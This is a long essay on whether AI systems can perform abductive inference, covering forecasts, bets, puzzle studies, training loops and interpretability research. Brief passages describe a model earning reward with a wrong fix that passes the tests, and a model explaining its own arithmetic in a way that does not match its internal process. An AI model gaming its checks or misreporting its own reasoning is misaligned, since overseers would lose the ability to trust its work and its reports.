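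Sutton developed the argument in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an episode of Training Data, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He and Javed, a former student, have founded a company to build the alternative, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. They argue that no training set can cover the particular client, workshop or city a system will encounter, so the system has to keep learning on the job.

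The technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. If a developer updates a whole network on one new example, the change damages what the network already knew. Sutton's remedy is to give each weight its own learned step size αᵢ, so that an update takes the form

wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ · ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where L is the error on the new example. Most weights would have a tiny αᵢ and barely move. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights, so that it has fresh material for new concepts. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but he and Javed describe this combination as something they hope to achieve in the next couple of years, and Javed thinks it would require training a new model from scratch.

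Javed concludes that people who make paradigm-shifting discoveries build new abstractions from experience and then plan with them, and that current systems completely lack this skill. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 looks like a small counterexample, because the model worked out in its own shorthand how each game behaved, and planned accordingly. It did so without changing any weights, which raises the question of whether learning requires changing them.

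In a 2025 essay, Patel explained why he thought it did. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast and rated their work five out of ten. A model would pick up his style partway through an essay, then lose it when the session ended. He compared giving a model written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing notes to the next. He argued that no set of notes would enable the next student to play Charlie Parker. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the gap between models and people is one of degree. He said models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, but that both weaknesses are shrinking.

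None of this matters much for a single joke. It matters more for a comedian who reworks a routine after every show, or a scientist who slowly learns which experiments tend to fail. It matters most for following events over months, although search tools and stored notes partly compensate.

### Forecasts with dates

The most detailed test of the critics' case is a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated December 30, 2024, list ten tasks:

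- Follow a new mainstream film; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
- Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries"; convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

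If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If this were an ordinary wager, the odds would make sense for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above about 91%. Even if AI manages the first six tasks, it would still need to do two of the last four. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but that was before most of the recent progress.

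The detailed terms help Brundage. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a product that does it. The ten tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed.

All the tasks remain formally open. The film task requires a system to know when to laugh, explain the characters' motives and how they changed, and summarize the plot without spoilers or made-up details. Explaining written jokes covers only a small part of this. A fair test would also need a film too new to have reviews or plot summaries in the training data.

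The video-game task looks closer, given ARC-AGI-3, but commercial games are much larger and many do not wait for the player to move. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted in late November 2026 that by 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game store. The task allows only minutes or hours to learn a game, so an AI that needed longer to beat it would still fail.

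The result of the discovery task may depend on what the judges mean by "paradigm-shifting". AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar reward. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that there was nevertheless "very little evidence" that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. For the proof-conversion task, Marcus and Brundage later narrowed the terms to proofs that build on existing computer-checkable libraries, and AI must now succeed on 20 out of 20 papers to pass.

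Patel's forecasts have changed a lot. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. That December, Patel (2025) argued in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models did not soon learn on the job, general intelligence was not imminent. By November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

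He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. He says that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won Olympiad gold, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI is strongest, because a program can measure whether a new training method works, and persistence and borrowed ideas can achieve a lot. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation group, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

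Patel has not changed his view of what models lack. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published eleven days later, he said that AI was still worse than people at almost everything and could not do his video editor's job. But he now expects AI systems that do AI research to find the missing learning methods themselves. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot game. Patel replied that general methods often come out of narrow problems, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on translation. The transformer did start that way, but people chose the translation problem and recognized the design's other uses.

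## The reply that prediction, search and feedback can produce inference

Each critic names something that trained systems lack. One reply is that researchers have often made such lists, and that more computing power has kept shortening them. The best-known version comes from Richard Sutton, who is also a critic of language models.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson*, from 70 years of AI research, that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and "by a large margin". The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes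 and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first, then stopped producing gains and eventually held back progress. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount of it.

Larson thinks AI needs a theory of abduction that nobody has. Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for one because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down. He says they should build in only search and learning, the methods that can find that complexity.

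However, the essay generalizes from a handful of fields where results are fairly easy to score. A chess game has a winner and a transcript can be checked against the recording, but there is no similar score for a guess about why the street is wet.

Sutton also doubts that language models follow his lesson. He told Training Data that they are both a positive and a negative example of it. They gained their abilities by using enormous amounts of computation to learn from the internet, but the internet contains a limited amount of human knowledge, and he expects dependence on it to hold them back.

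### What predicting text rewards

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview with Patel that predicting the next token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. His best-known example, from a talk that year quoted in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?*, is a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. To predict that name, a model has to work out who had the motive and the opportunity.

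A small calculation shows how training rewards inference. Suppose the novel has five suspects. A model that uses only their names might give each a probability of 0.2, while one that infers the answer from the clues might give the murderer 0.9. The training penalty for a token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the correct token, so the penalties are 1.61 and 0.11 respectively. Training moves the weights towards whatever produced the higher probability.

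A model that correctly names the culprit in a detective novel could have seen the answer in its training data, or could be using a rule of thumb that the least likely suspect did it. The name is also a tiny part of the novel. The argument is more convincing for text in general, because bug reports, case histories and gossip contain words that depend on an unstated cause too, and no single shortcut works for all of them.

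The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, predicted that networks given more data and computation would generalize, "becoming more Bayesian as problems get harder". A passage quoted in a reader's comment on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, uses addition to explain why. A network can memorize tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general procedure, so at first memorizing is easier. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and the web contains sums of every length. Eventually a procedure that adds digit by digit and carries is both smaller and more accurate than a table of memorized sums. On this account, larger models should pick up causal reasoning and logic in the same way. That is a conjecture, since nobody knows how compact a general procedure for explaining things would be.

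Sutskever went further when Patel asked whether a predictor of human text could ever do better than people. He answered that it might extrapolate to how a person with greater insight than anyone alive would behave. This is the weakest step in his argument, because training compares predictions only with existing text and so never tests predictions about such a person. The claim also fits poorly with his 2025 statement that models generalize much worse than people do.

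### Explanation as probability

If training does push a network towards inference, it helps to know what good inference would look like. Probability theory offers an answer. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the standard formula for a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h|e) ∝ P(e|h) × P(h).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(e|h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, P(h|e), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

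On a hypothetical street, rain falls on 30% of mornings, a cleaning truck comes on 2% and a pipe bursts on 1%. For simplicity, exactly one of these causes is at work whenever the street is wet. Any of the three would wet the street, so the likelihoods are all about 1. If a wet street is the only evidence, rain is by far the most likely cause, with a probability of 0.30 / 0.33, or about 91%.

Now the observer notices that the sidewalk is dry and the sun is shining. Rain would almost never produce that scene. A truck usually would, and a burst pipe sometimes would.

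| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of all the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 14% |
| Cleaning truck | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 76% |
| Burst pipe | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.021, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities. The truck's probability rises from 6% to 76% because a truck accounts for the dry sidewalk, even though rain is 15 times as common.

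Some philosophers think choosing the best explanation is just an informal version of this calculation. Others, including Douven, think a good explanation should get a bonus that the calculation leaves out. A computer could do the calculation with or without the bonus.

Critics reply, as they do about Bayesian networks, that the formula ranks hypotheses but does not supply them. For example, suppose there is a fourth possible cause, a neighbor washing a car at the curb, with a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 0.5. The product is 0.025, more than the other three products combined. The neighbor's posterior is then 54%, and the truck's falls to 35%. An observer who never thought of the neighbor would have been 76% sure of the truck and could not have told from the arithmetic that a cause was missing.

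Textbook theory avoids the problem by assuming a reasoner that, unlike any real one, already considers every possible hypothesis. A colleague of Dembski's described this ideal Bayesian reasoner in Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Language models have roughly the opposite problem. Floridi and colleagues say these models propose explanations but do not test them against reality unless developers add other systems, "which only proves the point". This does show a limit of the network alone, but the critics were predicting what AI would be able to do, and AI can include those other systems.

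### A loop that proposes and checks

A faulty calendar program makes a simple, invented example of how the parts fit together. The program counts the days between two dates. From February 28 to March 1 is one day in 2023, two days in 2000, which was a leap year, and one day in 1900, which was not. The program gets the first two right but returns two days for 1900. Finding the cause is a small act of abduction, and the loop goes like this:

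1. The model reads the code and the failed test, then writes eight attempts, each with a diagnosis and a repair. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A separate program applies each repair and runs all three tests.
3. Each attempt that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failures less so. Then it moves on to another problem.

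Four of the eight attempts might look like this:

| Diagnosis | 2023 | 2000 | 1900 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program always counts one day too many | 0 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Years ending in 00 are never leap years | 1 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Years ending in 00 are leap years only if 400 divides them | 1 | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| 1900 is a one-off exception | 1 | 2 | 1 | Passes |

If the other four fail, the group's average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The two successes score +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. These scores determine how much training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt.

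The hope is that training on many thousands of problems makes the model more likely to use methods that help in general, such as checking what the failing case has that the passing cases lack, instead of merely memorizing a calendar repair. After training, the first two steps still work by themselves. The weights stay fixed, and the model uses the test results as new evidence before it tries again.

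Here the model supplies the diagnoses itself. In the formula's terms, its tendency to propose some hypotheses more often than others acts as a prior, the tests act as a crude likelihood, and training shifts the prior towards the kinds of hypothesis that have worked.

Most of the proposals can be wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of finding the right explanation on each try, the chance that at least one of 500 independent tries finds it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A critic may call this brute force, but Peirce also expected guesses to be tested, and scientists discard most of their ideas.

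The calculation works only if the model has some chance of proposing the right idea. If it has none, more tries will not help, and training has no success to reward. Larson's argument is strongest for ideas far from anything the model can already produce. Verma's finding that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones supports this argument, although it comes from modest models.

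### Where nothing cheap can check the answer

The last row of the table shows one way the loop can go wrong. "1900 is a one-off exception" is a bad explanation, and the repair will fail in 2100, yet it passes every test and earns the same reward as the correct rule. A test for 2100 would catch the error, but somebody has to think of that test. Training teaches a model to pass the tests it is given, so it doesn't correct errors that those tests miss.

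The other problem is the time that testing takes. If a test takes a second, 500 proposals take less than ten minutes. If it takes a six-month experiment, 500 proposals tested one after another take 250 years. Testing is fast in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof, which helps to explain why AI's biggest successes have come in that field. Proposals about one-time events, such as why a candidate lost an election, can't be tested by rerunning the event.

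Simulation can make checking easier. When Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, criticized artificial training data on the podcast Training Data, the interviewer Sonya Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators. Javed replied that engineers had built those simulators, found where they departed from the real world and fixed them, probably several times. To simulate the right data for a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, he said a company would first need experts who understood the problem. Sutton added that no simulator captures the wear in a particular robot's motors or what other people are thinking. They propose that the system learn its own simulator from experience and keep correcting it.

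This is a good argument that people still do much of the work, but a weaker one that the loop cannot produce inference, since the loop seems to work once somebody has supplied the check.

Another approach is to reward the qualities of a good explanation directly. Salimi and colleagues called for this in their survey, and *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) tries a version of it. The method trains language models both to generate hypotheses and to select them. Its reward combines correctness with how much of the evidence the explanation covers and whether the explanation runs in the right direction between hypothesis and evidence. The correctness part still requires problems with known answers. The other parts can reward false explanations such as conspiracy theories, which cover the evidence very well.

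### Thagard's tests

The philosopher Paul Thagard has spent more than 40 years building computer models of human thinking. In a 2021 book he gave the leading AI systems low ratings and concluded that filling the gaps would probably take centuries. ChatGPT came out the following year, and Thagard (2026) writes that he has "never been so wrong so fast" in *AI Boom or Doom?*.

In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) proposed tests of both creating and evaluating hypotheses. He found that ChatGPT did both in many domains, though only with words and images. He also rejected the claims that such models are incapable of causal reasoning, understanding or creativity. These results are dated, since they come from before reasoning models were in general use, but they still count against the view that only the later methods made explanation possible.

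Thagard suggests that training could produce this ability by reconciling conflicting documents. If one document lists Toronto as the capital of Canada and many others list Ottawa, training overrides the error. He suspects that this kind of reconciliation, on a vast scale, gives a model something like a coherent picture of a subject, though he says researchers still need to demonstrate this. It works for Toronto because most documents are right, whereas most were wrong in Larson's example of astronomy before Copernicus.

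Thagard also saw the difference between a plausible hypothesis and a checked one. GPT-4 summarized his philosophy well, but when he asked how having a pet had affected it, the model invented a dog and described its influence. By the end of 2024, o1 answered that there was no published record of his owning a pet.

### Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander bet money on the optimistic view. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle in which a critic, usually Gary Marcus, finds simple tasks that a model fails, and a larger model then solves most of them. In January 2020, for example, Marcus had shown that GPT-2 could not add one trophy to two. Alexander tried nine of Marcus's failed prompts on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version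 4.5 out of 6. In case the model had seen the first set in training, he checked those results with similar questions of his own.

GPT-2 had about a billion weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, according to Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* on Astral Codex Ten, so scale was a natural explanation for the improvement. Alexander admitted he was extrapolating from a few past cases, and joked that this made him a "dumb pattern-matcher" too.

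The bet was about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw everything a prompt mentioned but often combined the pieces wrongly. When a prompt described an astronaut holding a fox that was wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor thought such failures showed the lack of an internal world model. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would get every detail right for at least three of five such prompts, given ten tries at each.

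Alexander declared victory prematurely, after three months. Evaluators at Surge AI, a data-labeling company, gave Google's Imagen one out of five, and in January 2024 they gave DALL-E 3 two. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five, each on the first try, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. The official judge was Gwern, a prominent advocate of scaling, but Marcus also accepted that Alexander had won.

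The result refutes Vitor's pessimism about those prompts. GPT-4o generated images by a different method from DALL-E 2, however, so the improvement may not have come from scale alone. Alexander found that GPT-4o still failed on a longer prompt, in which the fox had lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to overcome this limit by drawing part of the picture, checking the prompt and continuing.

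Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, replied that success on five prompts that had been public for three years is little evidence of the general ability. He asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures, and the model failed four times in a row. It also misread its own pictures when he asked it to find the mistakes, which is a problem for Alexander's remedy because the model would have to check its own work. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

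## The view that language models only appear to infer

Marcus looks for tasks that models fail. Floridi and colleagues make an argument that would hold even if he could no longer find any. They accept that language models often produce good explanations but deny that the models perform any abduction to produce them.

People write explanations in recognizable forms, with an observation, some possible causes, a "because" and a verdict. Critics argue that a model trained on enough of this text learns which words tend to fill the form. On this view, a model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, then picks the battery because such answers usually end by choosing one cause. A model trained only on astrology would likewise give answers that suit astrologers.

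They argue that the model cannot check its hypotheses. In one of their examples, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilled cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped on the coffee or that he fainted and dropped it, and it rates slipping as more likely. If Bob is diabetic and fainted, the model cannot find that out, and it tends to guess when it should ask for more information. They wrote this dialogue as an illustration, so it is not a test of any model. A doctor with the same two hypotheses would measure Bob's blood sugar, and a model with access to a meter could do the same.

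### Five objections and the replies

Floridi and colleagues answer five objections, and some of their answers work only for a network with no tools, feedback or checking.

Some skeptics think even comparing models to abductive reasoners gives models too much credit because, in their view, a model has no beliefs and infers nothing. Defenders of the comparison reply that it is only an analogy, but that the resemblance is systematic because human explanations shaped the models' output. This reply applies equally to models with tools.

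Other critics point to tests on which models beat people, such as abstract analogy puzzles. Floridi and colleagues answer that a model may have seen many similar puzzles, like a student who has memorized worked examples, and may fail if the format changes. This objection doesn't depend on the model lacking tools either, and researchers can test it. Floridi and colleagues add that models fail to detect their own contradictions. That objection does depend on the output going unchecked, because a system can reread its work or run it through a program.

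Critics also object that abduction requires a grasp of causes, which people use when they see smoke and infer a fire. A model, they say, only reads "smoke" and predicts "fire". They concede that text contains so much about causes that prediction is often enough to imitate causal reasoning, but they point out that the model has never pushed a cup off a table to see whether it falls. This objection depends heavily on the model's lack of feedback. A model that controls a robot can push the cup, and one that runs code can at least test causal claims about programs.

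Another possible objection is that models often write nonsense. Floridi and colleagues reply that newer models write much less of it. They say this supports their view, because new GPT versions added nothing extraordinary "apart from scale and the breadth of training data". Their description of what changed is wrong for the models of 2025, which were also trained with human feedback and with rewards for answers that passed a check.

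A final objection is that the argument might apply only to models that work by completing text. The critics answer that GPT-5.1 still does, since its hidden reasoning is just more text, and that if a future system needed an added "abduction engine", this would confirm that the network lacks abduction. This reply depends entirely on not counting tools and checks as part of the system, yet we credit a physician with a diagnosis even when it relies on a blood test. The reply also makes the thesis very hard to refute, because it treats any success without additions as imitation and credits any other success to the additions.

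### Apple's puzzle study

Floridi and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite a well-known Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, an actor could be with a rival agent only if the actor's own agent was there too. Models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size.

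Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11. The researchers suspected that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, which would fit the view that the models rely on pattern matching.

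*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) found a serious mistake in Apple's river-crossing test. Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models chose to cut long lists of moves short, and reported that several wrote a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He ran too few trials to be confident of the program result, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could recall.

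In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks. They noted that the models had failed well within their output limits. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first error came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi and on only the solvable crossings. It solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, but it still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time.

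One explanation is that models have the right method but make errors carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then fed it the words and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

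Small slips add up in the Tower of Hanoi as they do in LeCun's argument about long answers. If errors are again independent and permanent, and each move is correct with probability p, the chance of a perfect solution is p to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |

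So accuracy can fall sharply even when a solver knows the method perfectly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. They found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond certain thresholds, and they treat this as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to fail gradually. But the formula behind this table, which they also give, predicts a sharp drop from slips alone.

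However, a model with 99% accuracy per move should complete an 11-move crossing about 90% of the time, so slips do not explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure at that length. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with crossings of that size.

### Kambhampati and Bubeck

In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described a dispute between Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI. Two months earlier, an OpenAI reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry.

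Kambhampati accepts the result, and said "We are in wondrous times", but he disputes the usual explanation of it. His working hypothesis is that models do "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the steps a model writes are like words people mumble to jog their memory, and their meaning hardly matters as long as they bring up something useful. He thinks models have improved most in mathematics and code because a program can check the results there and turn them into training signals.

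Bubeck called Apple's results "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Quanta Magazine reports no test of this. Utsho and colleagues used models older than GPT-5.5, so their results do not contradict him. He also said that the model behind the geometry proof was "reasoning like a human would", without an outside proof checker, and that anyone could read its reasoning. But OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so it is poor evidence of how the original model found the proof.

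The proof is better evidence. Nobody had written it before, so the model could not have retrieved it whole. Kambhampati can answer that the model combined pieces of existing proofs, but mathematicians do that too, so he needs to say how much recombination still counts as retrieval. Bubeck has good evidence that the models work, but much less evidence that they work like people.

### Evidence other than scores

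Researchers have directly tested the claim that models only know familiar formats by rewording jokes and planning problems while keeping their structure. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new planning tasks, such as delivering packages by truck, then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a program checked their plans.

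| Solver | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Floridi and colleagues' prediction fits GPT-4.1's results perfectly but Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly at all. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognized four of the eight types of task despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban, a box-pushing game, from its grid. It might therefore have used remembered solutions. But the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by only seven among the types it recognized and by the same number among the others, so recognition cannot account for most of its success. The conventional planner was still far cheaper to run.

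A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines this with grid puzzles, where the rule might be to remove the top and bottom objects. Someone who grasps that rule can apply it to objects of any size or color. The cognitive scientist and AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues found that models sometimes scored well by using surface-level "shortcuts", according to Quanta Magazine.

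Another test is whether the steps a model writes cause its answer. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained models on mazes, each paired with a record of how a standard search algorithm had solved it. They trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that the steps had nothing to do with the maze. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that accuracy was high when all the records were correct and when all were swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. They suggest that a consistent pattern in the steps matters more than their meaning. Models trained on complicated mazes also wrote very long "searches" for mazes with no walls, and often failed to solve them.

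These models were trained for one narrow task, so large general models may behave differently. Even if the steps are meaningless, inference could still take place in the network's internal activity, so researchers have to look there to find out.

### Looking inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes particular prompts. They trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using "features", patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then worked out which features activated which others.

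When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. Neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned Texas. To check that this step mattered, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorized association alongside the two-step route.

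Another of their examples, unlike working out a capital, comes close to abduction. They described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated internal features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention, and those had activated features for its other signs. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer was to check her appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem.

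This counts against the claim that models reproduce only the form of an explanation, because a diagnosis that nobody had supplied determined the model's next question. Still, obstetrics textbooks cover pre-eclampsia, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a clear case of what Floridi and colleagues describe. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. The answer was right, but the explanation came from human text and did not match what the network had done.

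In newer work on full-sized reasoning models, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps that leading open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, Quanta Magazine reports. Removing half of them barely hurt performance. That leaves many steps that do have an effect. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) describes Gemini models working through block-stacking problems by listing which blocks they had to remove to reach each one they needed. The amount of reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as expected if the model uses the text as working memory. Kambhampati and colleagues object that Google does not show its models' actual intermediate text, and that in their maze experiments the length of the text no longer corresponded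 to difficulty on unfamiliar problems.

### Resembling people and being right

Whether a model infers as people do is a separate question from whether it reliably finds correct explanations in new cases. If its process is unlike ours, its written steps may be a poor record of how it got an answer. Exams designed for people may also mislead, because a person who passes usually has other abilities that the model may lack. But a different process doesn't mean that the model's answers are wrong or that it will fail on new problems. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which is useful even though nobody knows what associations it relies on.

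If a system reliably explains new cases, Larson was wrong about what machine learning can do, whatever happens inside the network. That would not show that the system understands its explanations. It is also fair to test for this ability with the model's tools included, since people will use the model and tools together.

To infer reliably, a model has to choose a good explanation and act on it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed to do this in unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 4.7 settled confidently on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 produced more ideas and, in one game, correctly identified the mirroring, but then switched to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong. According to ARC Prize's report on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, by September 2026 that model was writing down the rules of such games and using them to plan its moves.

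How a model reaches an answer matters most for reliability when nobody can check the answer. If a model explains why a candidate lost an election, evidence that it weighed the relevant causes would be a reason to trust the explanation. Relying on its written reasoning instead is risky. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not verify a model's answers were more likely to accept them, including the wrong ones, when they saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it.

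## Solving mysteries: puzzles, diagnosis and a real case

In Larson's murder example, an investigator has to gather evidence, think of suspects and decide which one the evidence fits best. Most tests of AI cover only the last step, because an answer picked from a list is easy to mark.

### Detective stories with a list of suspects

In 2023 Maksym Del and Mark Fishel published True Detective, a set of 191 mystery puzzles from a website where visitors try to solve them. The stories average about 1,200 words, and each comes with a multiple-choice question. Visitors got 47% right on average, and the best of them got more than 80%. GPT-4 got 38%, while older GPT-3 models got 28%, barely better than guessing.

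Language models have since overtaken the average visitor. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *AbductionBench*, gave 50 of the puzzles to eight newer models, and the best scored 73.3%. The best human solvers scored higher, though with only 50 puzzles the model's score could easily be off by ten points. The puzzles had also been online for years before these models were trained, so some of the improvement may come from memory.

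The puzzles do seem to require weighing many clues. The researchers also tested Jev, a commercial decision system that is not a language model and returns a choice without explanation. It scored 88.0% at choosing explanations for everyday events, about as well as the best language models, but 36.0% on True Detective.

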